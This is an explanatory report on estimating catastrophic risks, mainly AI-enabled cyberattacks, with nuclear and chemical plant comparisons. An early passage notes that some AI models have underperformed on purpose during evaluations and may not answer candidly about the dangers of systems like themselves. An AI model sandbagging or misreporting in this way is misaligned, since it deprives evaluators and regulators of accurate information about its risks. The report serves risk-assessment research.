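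Language models are already fairly good at ordinary forecasting. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, superforecasters scored 0.081, and many models did better than the median member of the public. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 the best general-purpose models were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of all users of the forecasting website Metaculus, but were still well behind its professional forecasters.

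These results are for questions that resolve soon, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of rare catastrophes. Comparing a model with human experts is also a limited check, because the experts can be wrong. A model that had copied the virologists' predictions for the Active Site trial would have passed this check despite being wrong by a factor of about eight.

Using a model to estimate risks from AI itself raises a more basic objection, because the model resembles the systems it is assessing. If a model cannot identify a way to misuse AI, its estimate will omit that route, even though a person using a similar model might find it. A model may also repeat published estimates from its training data, which would look like independent support for them. Some models have underperformed when researchers evaluated them, so analysts can't assume that a model will answer candidly about the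 dangers of systems like itself.

Asking a model the same question many times does not solve this. A hundred answers from one model are closer to one expert's opinion than to a panel's, even if the analyst tells the model to play a different specialist each time. Using several developers' models helps somewhat, but those models have learned from much of the same text. Analysts can test models on questions whose answers appeared after the models' training ended, and can have people independently estimate a sample of the same probabilities. Analysts should be especially careful with estimates that would make an AI system look safe enough to release.

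## How have the methods been adapted to AI, and who uses them?

In 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed how finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories assess risk, to find methods that companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities could use. They started with the techniques listed in an international standard on risk assessment and narrowed them to ten by dropping those that cover only business losses and those designed to check hardware or keep people reliable at routine tasks.

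| Technique | What analysts do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Imagine how the future might unfold and look for dangers in it | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Work back from a risk by repeatedly asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Risk typologies | Sort risks into categories | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draw causes, consequences and the links between them | Recommended |
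| Delphi | Collect and combine experts' forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the chance of the others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie | Mark the barriers before and after a central event | Recommended |
| STPA | Look for ways that controls could fail to have the intended effect | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Answer standard questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
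| Risk matrices | Place each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett left out fault trees and event trees, which they thought might be too simple on their own for catastrophes with technical, economic and political causes. They warned that their ten techniques would not be enough and said companies should also test their models for dangerous abilities. Researchers who have since built complete methods for AI have mostly returned to fault trees and event trees, but have had to change how analysts use them.

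### What had to change

A reactor analyst can divide a plant into pumps, valves and cables, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into working parts like these. The model may also fail in new ways, such as meeting its stated goal by a route its designers never considered. Analysts therefore cannot list all the failures in advance, which a fault tree requires them to do.

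An AI model's abilities tend to improve together, so analysts can't update one probability and leave the rest unchanged, as they could when a nuclear plant replaces a pump.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, whereas a pump's failure rate would probably change very little in 17 months. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. By October 2025, 17 months later, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve about 55 per cent, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

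### From test scores to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues published a six-step method in December 2025. They try to keep their estimates current by covering AI models more capable than today's. The cyber study applies the method to attacks on companies, infrastructure and governments.

Analysts first choose the scenarios. Combining every kind of attacker, target and attack would give 560 possibilities in cybersecurity alone. The team favoured attacks that had been common and removed duplicates, unrealistic combinations and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. Nine scenarios remained, from phishing (tricking people with fake messages) by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The scenarios classify attackers using RAND's five levels.

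In the second step, analysts break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They can split the chance of success into smaller parts, which are easier to match with tests of AI ability. But experts may then picture a different attack for each part, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen.

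Third, they estimate all these quantities for a world without AI, mainly from incident records and past cases. To test whether an expert reviewer would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and gave all twelve to one reviewer. He objected to all three. He was clearly paying attention, but this small test does not show that the other nine were right.

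The fourth step is to choose a test of AI ability for each quantity. The cyber study used Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Neither measures how well a model deceives people, although some scenarios depend on deception.

Fifth, experts estimate how much AI would help. They consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate, for each one, what the quantity would be if that were the hardest task an AI model could reliably do. Joining these estimates gives a curve that relates test score to risk. When a company releases a new model, analysts can read its risk from the curve without consulting the experts again. But once models can do every task on the test, the analysts need a harder test and new estimates.

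Finally, the analysts combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each set of values comes from a single expert, so a pessimistic expert's high estimates stay together. The simulation produces a range for the yearly damage in dollars.

Because the four quantities are multiplied together, modest increases in each can greatly increase the expected damage. If a new AI model raised the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by a fifth each, the chance of success by half, and the damage per success by a tenth, the expected damage would rise to about 2.4 times its previous level.

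Similarly, the cyber study estimated more damage with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four quantities was the main reason across all of them. The team divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 groups. AI helped most with three of these groups: getting into a system, running malicious code, and causing the final damage. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

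The team had already left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so seven out of nine does not mean that AI helps with most cyberattacks. The human evidence is also thin, because only nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the team used language models as simulated experts for the other scenarios. On the scenario that both estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk than the models did, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

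The method deals only partly with the other two problems. Because the quantities depend on test scores, they rise together as AI improves. But the method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Analysts using such a network normally add a term for unlisted routes, but the team set this term to zero. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average damage, but not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the total too low if a few attacks cause enormous losses.

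### A network for deciding when a risk is too high

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. Analysts break the threshold into variables they can measure, and connect those that influence one another to form a Bayesian network. They take the probabilities from tests of AI models, incident reports, historical data and experts. The network gives the chance that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives.

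This example network has three variables and invented numbers. There is a 30 per cent chance that an AI model writes fake messages as well as an expert. If it does, the chance of a large rise in fraud attempts is 80 per cent, and if not, 20 per cent. If attempts rise, the chance of intolerable losses is 50 per cent, and if not, 5 per cent. The overall chance of a rise is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 per cent. The overall chance of intolerable losses is 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.05, or about 22 per cent.

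If a test shows that the model writes like an expert, the chance of a rise in fraud attempts becomes 80 per cent and the chance of intolerable losses becomes 41 per cent. A company that had set a 30 per cent limit on the chance of such losses would have to act. Analysts can also reason backwards from a rise in fraud attempts. If attempts rise and nobody has tested the model, the chance that it writes like an expert goes up from 30 to about 63 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.38).

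Analysts can treat an expert's opinion as if it were data. Suppose an expert estimates a success rate of 20 per cent, and the analyst decides to count that opinion as ten observations, two of them successes. If the analyst later records eight successes in 20 real cases, the combined estimate is ten in 30, or 33 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues used phishing as their example and gathered evidence for variables such as how convincing AI-written messages are and how many attacks occur. In one experiment they cite, 54 per cent of people clicked on links sent by a fully automated system, about as many as for messages from human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing messages. They also cite industry counts showing about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. These counts are much weaker evidence about AI than the experiment,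 because many other things changed in those five years. The network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold.

A larger network needs many more probabilities. If a variable has five causes, each either present or absent, analysts need its probability for each of the 32 combinations. Somebody also has to keep reviewing the diagram for missing variables, since updating the probabilities with new evidence doesn't add them.

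Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation typically needs historical records. Analysts can also use the two together. The cyber study combined its estimates in a Bayesian network, ran the simulation inside it, and used experts' ranges where records were missing.

### Searching the system for hazards

The method from Wisakanto and colleagues deals most directly with failures that nobody can list in advance. Assessors start with expert opinion and the AI system's specifications and test results. They then work through four types of "aspects" of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (such as the tools and accounts it can use), and the areas of life it could affect.

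Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors treat both competence and incompetence as sources of danger. For example, a system might help someone do harm because it knows a lot about medicine, or mislead a doctor because it knows little. Assessors also look at how aspects combine, and trace chains of events forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

They then assign each risk's likelihood and severity to broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues have published a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators that turns these entries into a report card for the whole system.

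If a scenario has a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 1 and 100 a year. A range this wide is appropriate when there is little data. But a safeguard that halved the risk might leave it in the same band, so the improvement would not appear on the report card.

Going through a system's aspects should lead assessors to dangers they would otherwise miss, but it takes a lot of work. A system with 60 aspects has 1,770 pairs that might interact, and Murray and colleagues warn that the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto co-wrote that paper.

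### Fixed requirements and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates of risk with fixed requirements. For example, a regulator might require a nuclear plant to keep its cooling if any one pump fails, and also require the chance of a meltdown to stay below a certain figure. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

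Fixed requirements protect the public when the estimates are wrong. Even if pumps fail ten times as often as the analysts thought, the plant can still survive the loss of any one pump.

AI developers can offer few guarantees of this sort, because they do not fully understand how their models reach decisions. They can restrict what a model can access, but safety then depends on the restriction holding. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose behaviour people can verify. They also suggest that developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

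According to Murray and colleagues, most structured work on AI scenarios has so far gone into safety cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use in their research and policies. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from that claim and divides it into smaller claims, whereas a risk model starts from a hazard and follows events towards a harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a safety case for an AI system typically rests on one of three arguments: the model cannot cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it.

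A company needs very strong evidence for every part of such an argument. If safety depends on ten independent claims and the company is 99 per cent sure of each, it can be only about 90 per cent sure that all ten are true. To be 99 per cent sure overall, it would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of each.

A risk model can support a safety case but cannot replace one. If a company claims that its AI model adds little to the danger of an attack on a power grid, a risk model could list the possible routes to an attack and estimate the risk from each. The safety case would explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

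### Legal duties

European law comes closest to requiring an AI risk model. The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which can show they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Measure 3.3 of the Code covers "systemic risk modelling" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

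Signatories are supposed to use "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define these, and Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that there was still no consensus on what they were. One company could therefore submit a range of dollar losses and another a set of bands, which the EU's AI Office would have trouble comparing.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The law also leaves most details of the method to developers, which gives them a reason to make vague commitments that are harder to violate.

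### What developers have promised

Developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, with safeguards for each, instead of estimating the resulting harm. Jackson and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks in a January 2026 paper.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it can … |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
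| Microsoft ("High") | Give "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill in a highly disruptive attack |
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate their use |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish, far more cheaply than criminals' services or in a short time |
| Magic | Make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure, among other criteria |

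These thresholds include parts of a threat model. Microsoft and Amazon specify the attacker's skill, and Meta links each threshold to a scenario and its outcome. But the thresholds generally lack probabilities, and each company has to decide for itself what "meaningful" means. OpenAI's 2023 draft included a number, more than doubling productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later removed it for reasons that aren't known.

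Jackson and colleagues also criticise the thresholds for being yes-or-no. A model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, even if their expected harm is nearly the same. The researchers think companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and may miss a steady increase in common ones.

Many companies also judge a new model by how much it adds to the risk from AI systems already available. If each release could add 10 per cent to the existing risk and still count as acceptable, ten such releases in a row would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

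In 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The table compares the median developer with a hypothetical one that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
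|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, the problem Wisakanto and colleagues set out to address. Governance had the largest gap between the median and the best practices, perhaps because companies can copy audits and risk officers from other industries more easily than they can invent ways to analyse AI. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit.

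The ratings cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. The raters also had a stake in the standard, which came from an earlier paper led by one of them, Campos. He and two others had helped develop the six-step method.

Some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. A company may have good reasons, such as evidence that a safeguard does not work. But unless it publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or lowering its standards.

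## Do different teams using one method reach the same result?

A regulator comparing two companies' risk models needs to know how much of the difference comes from the analysts. If two competent teams would give very different answers about the same AI system, one company's lower estimate may show only that its analysts were more optimistic. Most tests of this have been in the chemical and nuclear industries, where researchers asked several teams to analyse the same plant. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people notice when part of an analysis is missing.

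### A car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed one group of experienced mechanics a tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of these branches.

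Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group put 40 of 100 cases in those three branches and 10 in "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 in "all other problems", since the removed causes still stop cars from starting. If they put only 25 there, the other 25 must have gone to the three branches they could still see. Those branches would get 75 cases instead of 50, so they would look 50% more important than they should.

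The participants were largely insensitive to what was missing from the tree and moved only some of the missing cases to "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues also found that participants judged a cause more important when it was shown as two branches instead of one, while adding more detail to the tree had little effect. Two teams that agreed about every fact could therefore give different estimates because one drew a cause as one branch and the other drew it as two.

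In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations for the mistake. People may fail to think of causes they cannot see, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results mainly supported the first explanation, and uncertainty about the branches sometimes made the mistake worse. This suggests that one simple precaution would be for reviewers to list causes themselves before they look at the tree.

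The mechanics were judging a tree that someone else had drawn, and professional analysts who spend months on a plant would probably notice more. But the mechanics had presumably seen the missing faults many times at work, and nobody has that kind of experience with an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic. When analysts add an "other" branch to a tree for one of these risks, they are more likely to underestimate that branch than to overestimate it.

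### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001 the European ASSURANCE project asked seven teams from companies, regulators, research institutes and a university to analyse the same plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams visited the site once, received the same documents and could ask questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

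Six of the teams estimated how often the same accidents would happen. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, first when each team made its own assumptions and then when the organisers set some of them.

| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The connection to a ship fails | 1,400 | 620 |
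| The connection to a truck fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams differed so much over the 10-inch pipe partly because they had analysed different things. One team counted 10 metres of pipe, and two others counted 900 metres. One assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all the time. When the organisers told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, most of the disagreement disappeared.

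Engineers at a real plant could settle such questions by measuring the pipe and asking the staff. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore attributed some of the original spread to the exercise itself, in which the teams had little contact with the plant's employees. Two teams analysing AI misuse may disagree about how many criminals would try an attack, but they cannot settle this by taking a measurement or asking staff.

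The common assumptions helped much less with other accidents. For the connection to a truck, the team with the most detailed analysis had split the failure into four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving, a defective flange (the rim where two pipes join) and a faulty connection. It found failure data only for the first and had to guess the rest, and the guesses made up most of the total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times.

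The disagreement over the truck's tank grew in the second round, when one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold and the others changed by no more than about half. Across all eleven accidents, the highest and lowest final estimates differed by a factor of at most about 100 for seven accidents and more than 200 for the other four.

Some of the agreement was also weaker evidence than it looks. In the second round, three of the six teams gave exactly the same frequency for a major leak from the plant's feed pipe. They had probably used the same general failure rate from published tables, so an error in the tables would have made all three wrong.

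### Agreement on the order

The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely. In the first round, four of the six ranked the connection to a ship first, and all six ranked the bursting of a truck's tank last or nearly last. In the second round, all six ranked the ship connection first, although their estimates for it ranged from once in 125 years to once in about 77,000 years. A manager who could afford to prevent only one kind of accident, and who considered only frequency, would therefore have chosen the same one whichever team she hired.

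The ranking of the accidents was not completely stable. The team that raised its estimate for the truck's tank accident moved it from the least likely of the eleven to the fourth most likely.

The seventh team used a different method and reached nearly the opposite order. It counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before each accident could happen, instead of estimating frequencies. It ranked the failure of the ship connection among the least likely accidents because there were four barriers against it, and the bursting of a truck's tank among the most likely because there were only one or two.

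Lauridsen and colleagues explained that the count did not reflect how strong the barriers were. If each of four independent barriers fails half the time, all four will fail together about once in 16 attempts. A single barrier that fails once in a million attempts is far safer. A regulator can learn very little from an AI company's list of five safeguards against misuse until someone has tested how often each one fails and how often they fail together.

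### From frequencies to decisions

The teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would spread. For a pressurised storage tank bursting in calm weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1 per cent of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank spilling into the river, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Scientists had not settled how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water, and the teams assumed anywhere from 8 to 60 per cent.

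The teams disagreed partly because they interpreted the refrigerated tank scenario, a "catastrophic rupture", differently. Some took it to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed that 40 per cent of the roof failed. The phrase "loss of control of an AI system" is at least as ambiguous, so two teams asked to estimate its probability might be estimating different events.

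These differences would have affected what people could build nearby. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where someone living there all year would have at least a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of being killed by an accident at the plant. The average radius of that area ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For a yearly chance of 1 in a million, the range was narrower, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

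All the teams would still have told the authorities that the plant was too dangerous. Under the Dutch limit on risk to the public, an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 should not kill more than ten people, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. However, the organisers had invented a much denser population than the real one, which put the risk far above the limit. With a hundredfold disagreement about a plant close to the limit, some teams would have found it acceptable and others would not.

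### Predicting operators' mistakes

The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, organised an earlier series of comparisons. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and event sequences. In the second, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

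Lauridsen and colleagues report that in the exercise on system reliability, each team's stated range of error was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. For example, if one team put the probability of a failure at 1 in 10,000 and another put it at 1 in 1,000, and each thought it could be wrong by a factor of three either way, their ranges would not overlap. This matters for every method in which analysts put a range around a probability, because anyone who saw only one of the analyses would think the answer was much more certain than it was.

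The exercise on human error was the largest that researchers have described in detail. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. They used human reliability analysis, a group of methods for estimating how likely people are to make particular mistakes. One task was to predict errors during routine tests of a German reactor's water system. The other was to predict whether operators would correctly diagnose a loss of outside power and respond within the roughly 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level.

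*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the organisers removed one source of disagreement after another from the first task. Initially, each team chose its own method and which steps of the work to analyse. The teams divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their answers.

In the second phase, the organisers told all the teams to estimate the chance of the same two mistakes, one of which was leaving valves open after a test. They also asked the teams to rely mainly on two methods, THERP and SLIM. In THERP, analysts look up basic error rates in tables and adjust them for the conditions. In SLIM, experts rate the conditions that affect performance and convert the ratings into a probability. The estimates still varied widely.

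In the third phase, the organisers supplied the whole analysis of one mistake except the final number. The spread narrowed but remained considerable. Teams using THERP had looked in different tables or chosen different rows of the same table.

Many estimates differed by several orders of magnitude even after the organisers had removed the differences in how teams modelled the task. THERP gave the most consistent results between teams, but teams using the same method still varied considerably. The results of THERP and SLIM often matched, but some teams had used figures from THERP to set the scale for SLIM, so the match is not fully independent evidence for either method.

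The teams that analysed the work in the most detail tended to miss the most important mistakes. They sometimes added details that the documents did not support, and may have lost sight of the larger steps. In both exercises, more detail did not reliably improve the analysis.

Boring and colleagues criticised the design of the human error exercise as well. The organisers compared single estimates without the ranges around them, so some of the disagreements may have fallen within the teams' stated uncertainty. They also made teams use SLIM without recording how much experience each had with it, so an odd result might have come from a team's inexperience rather than a flaw in the method.

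### Separating the method from the team

If one team using method A estimates a 1 per cent chance of error and another using method B estimates 10 per cent, the difference could come from the methods or the teams. Having two teams use each method helps separate these explanations. If both teams using A estimate about 1 per cent and both using B estimate about 10 per cent, the methods are probably responsible. If each method produces one estimate of 1 per cent and one of 10 per cent, the difference probably comes from how the teams applied the methods.

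The NRC describes a later international study in which teams predicted how real crews would perform in simulated reactor accidents. Organisations from ten countries took part, and the crews were tested at a simulator in Halden, Norway. Boring, Forester and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study* that its main purpose was to check the predictions against what the crews did. It was less suited to testing whether teams using the same method agree, because all but one of the methods had only a single team. An American study then gave each method to more than one team to see how much the analysts contributed to differences in the predictions.

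According to the NRC's account of the pilot phase, the organisers of the international study also decided in advance which crew actions the teams should analyse. This made the answers comparable, but it removed the step that had caused the most trouble at Ispra. Good agreement in such a study would therefore not show that teams working alone would choose the same actions.

### Do different methods find different hazards?

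The ammonia project also compared ways of finding hazards. Some teams worked back from a major accident to its causes, much as in a fault tree. Others asked what would happen if each pressure, temperature or device went wrong, and a third group used checklists for each area of the plant. Most teams combined more than one approach. Their chosen scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important hazards.

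In an earlier European exercise, eleven teams analysed an ammonia plant. Most looked systematically for ways the process could fail, while four listed every plausible break in a pipe or component. Boring and colleagues report that the two approaches led to quite different results, and that teams using the same approach also differed, since each approach left many choices to the analyst. Failure rates calculated from fault trees differed considerably from those taken from historical records.

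Counting the hazards each team finds is a poor way to compare methods. When Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA, the two methods produced lists of equal length but different content. One researcher carried out both analyses, so the comparison could not show whether different people using STPA would find the same problems. Thomas's trial with nuclear regulators came closer to testing this, because several groups used STPA on the same kinds of system.

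Analysts can use the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose the teams work separately and each finds 20 hazards, 10 of which are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all hazards. That would put the total at about 40, and since the teams found 30 between them, about 10 would remain that neither noticed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in the next catch.

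This estimate is usually too low because some hazards are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. Two teams with the same training could produce identical lists that omit ten hazards.

### From ammonia to catastrophe

An ammonia store is much easier to analyse than a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the misuse of an AI model. Its equipment is ordinary and has decades of failure records, and the analysts could walk round it. None of the teams had to predict what an attacker would do. The methods would probably give less consistent results for these catastrophes, because analysts have to rely on judgement at nearly every step.

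Small disagreements can also multiply along a chain of events. If one team's estimate is three times another's at each of five stages, its overall probability will be 243 times as high. If each team is higher at some stages and lower at others, the differences will partly cancel out. But a generally pessimistic team is likely to be higher at most stages, and the team with the highest estimate for the ship connection also had the highest for the truck connection.

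Some work on biological and AI risk gives a rough idea of the problem, though it was not designed to test repeatability. The two official assessments of the planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas gave very different results, but the second was a revision of the first by people who knew how critics had responded to it. In the study of AI and cybercrime by Murray and colleagues, estimates from human experts and language models also differed widely for the one scenario that both assessed. Both used a risk model that the researchers had already built, similar to the later phases at Ispra. Separate teams building their own risk models might have differed more.

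A proper test would give the same AI system or laboratory to several teams, with at least two using each method. Boring and colleagues recommend choosing teams with roughly equal experience, asking them all about the same events, and recording each team's assumptions and ranges as well as its final numbers. The Ispra organisers' phases would also be worth copying, because giving every team the same scenarios and definitions from the start would make the answers easier to compare but would hide how differently the teams would have defined the problem themselves.

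## Do the results match what later happened?

Several teams can agree on an estimate and all be wrong, so analysts would also like to compare estimates with events. For rare disasters, this can take a very long time. Suppose a company claims that its reactors have a serious accident once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If accidents happen independently at a steady rate λ, the probability of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is:

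P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

The table applies this formula to 3,000 reactor-years.

| True rate per reactor-year | Chance of no accidents | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 80% |

A record with no accidents would count against a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it would barely help distinguish the company's claimed rate from one ten times lower. Two accidents would be much stronger evidence, because if the claim were true, the chance of two or more would be less than 4 per cent, and the chance of three or more only 0.4 per cent.

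The two official assessments of the planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas gave estimates of the risk of an escape causing an infection that differed more than 600-fold. The laboratory's safety record might not show which estimate was closer. Even if the higher one was right, the laboratory would have a 78 per cent chance of operating for ten years without such an escape, and a 30 per cent chance of operating for fifty years without one.

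### Counting core-damage accidents

Reactors have run long enough to allow a rough comparison. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counted eight commercial reactors whose cores had partly or wholly melted by the end of 2012, over 15,247 reactor-years of operation. Three were at Fukushima in Japan, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. That is about one core melt per 1,900 reactor-years.

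Raju compared this record with the figures manufacturers had calculated for three newer designs, which ranged from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year. If all reactors had been that safe, the expected number of accidents in the industry's history would have been about 0.01 at most. Even after counting Fukushima as one accident and allowing for reactors becoming safer over time, he put the probability that any of the manufacturers' figures was right at about 1 in 100 billion or less.

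That result depends heavily on the assumption that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early ones. The highest of the manufacturers' figures is about 740 times lower than the average rate in the record, so Raju's assumption had almost ruled that figure out before he looked at the data. His calculation is strong evidence that reactors already in use were less safe than the manufacturers claimed, but weaker evidence about a new design that may have removed old faults.

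The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the estimated rate of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This less extreme rate is harder to check because whether the world record fits it depends on which accidents count. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) collected several counts that researchers had published after Fukushima. This table includes counts by three of those researchers, Cochran, Kaiser and Lelieveld, and by Raju.

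| Analyst | Accidents counted | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11, including early and experimental reactors that had supplied a power grid | 1,300 |
| Raju | 8, at commercial reactors only | 1,900 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6, without the doubtful cases | 2,600 |
| Kaiser | 3, with Fukushima as one | About 5,000 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | 4, at Chernobyl and Fukushima only | About 5,000, after a downward adjustment |

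If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in Raju's 15,247 reactor-years would be about 1.5. The chance of eight or more would be about 0.02 per cent, so eight accidents would practically rule out that rate. The chance of three or more would be about 20 per cent, so Kaiser's count of three would not be very surprising.

Raju's count of eight accidents is too high for this test, because the formula treats accidents as independent and one tsunami caused all three accidents at Fukushima. If Fukushima counts once, Raju's list has six accidents, and the chance of at least six is about 0.5 per cent. Kaiser's count of three may be too low, since he left out smaller accidents in which some fuel melted. A fair comparison has to use the same definition of core damage as the risk assessment.

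Researchers also lack an official list of nuclear accidents, so *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed the record from published literature. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting examined whether operators had learned from past accidents. In a related study, they estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning, depending on whether they used a newspaper's list of accidents or one by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

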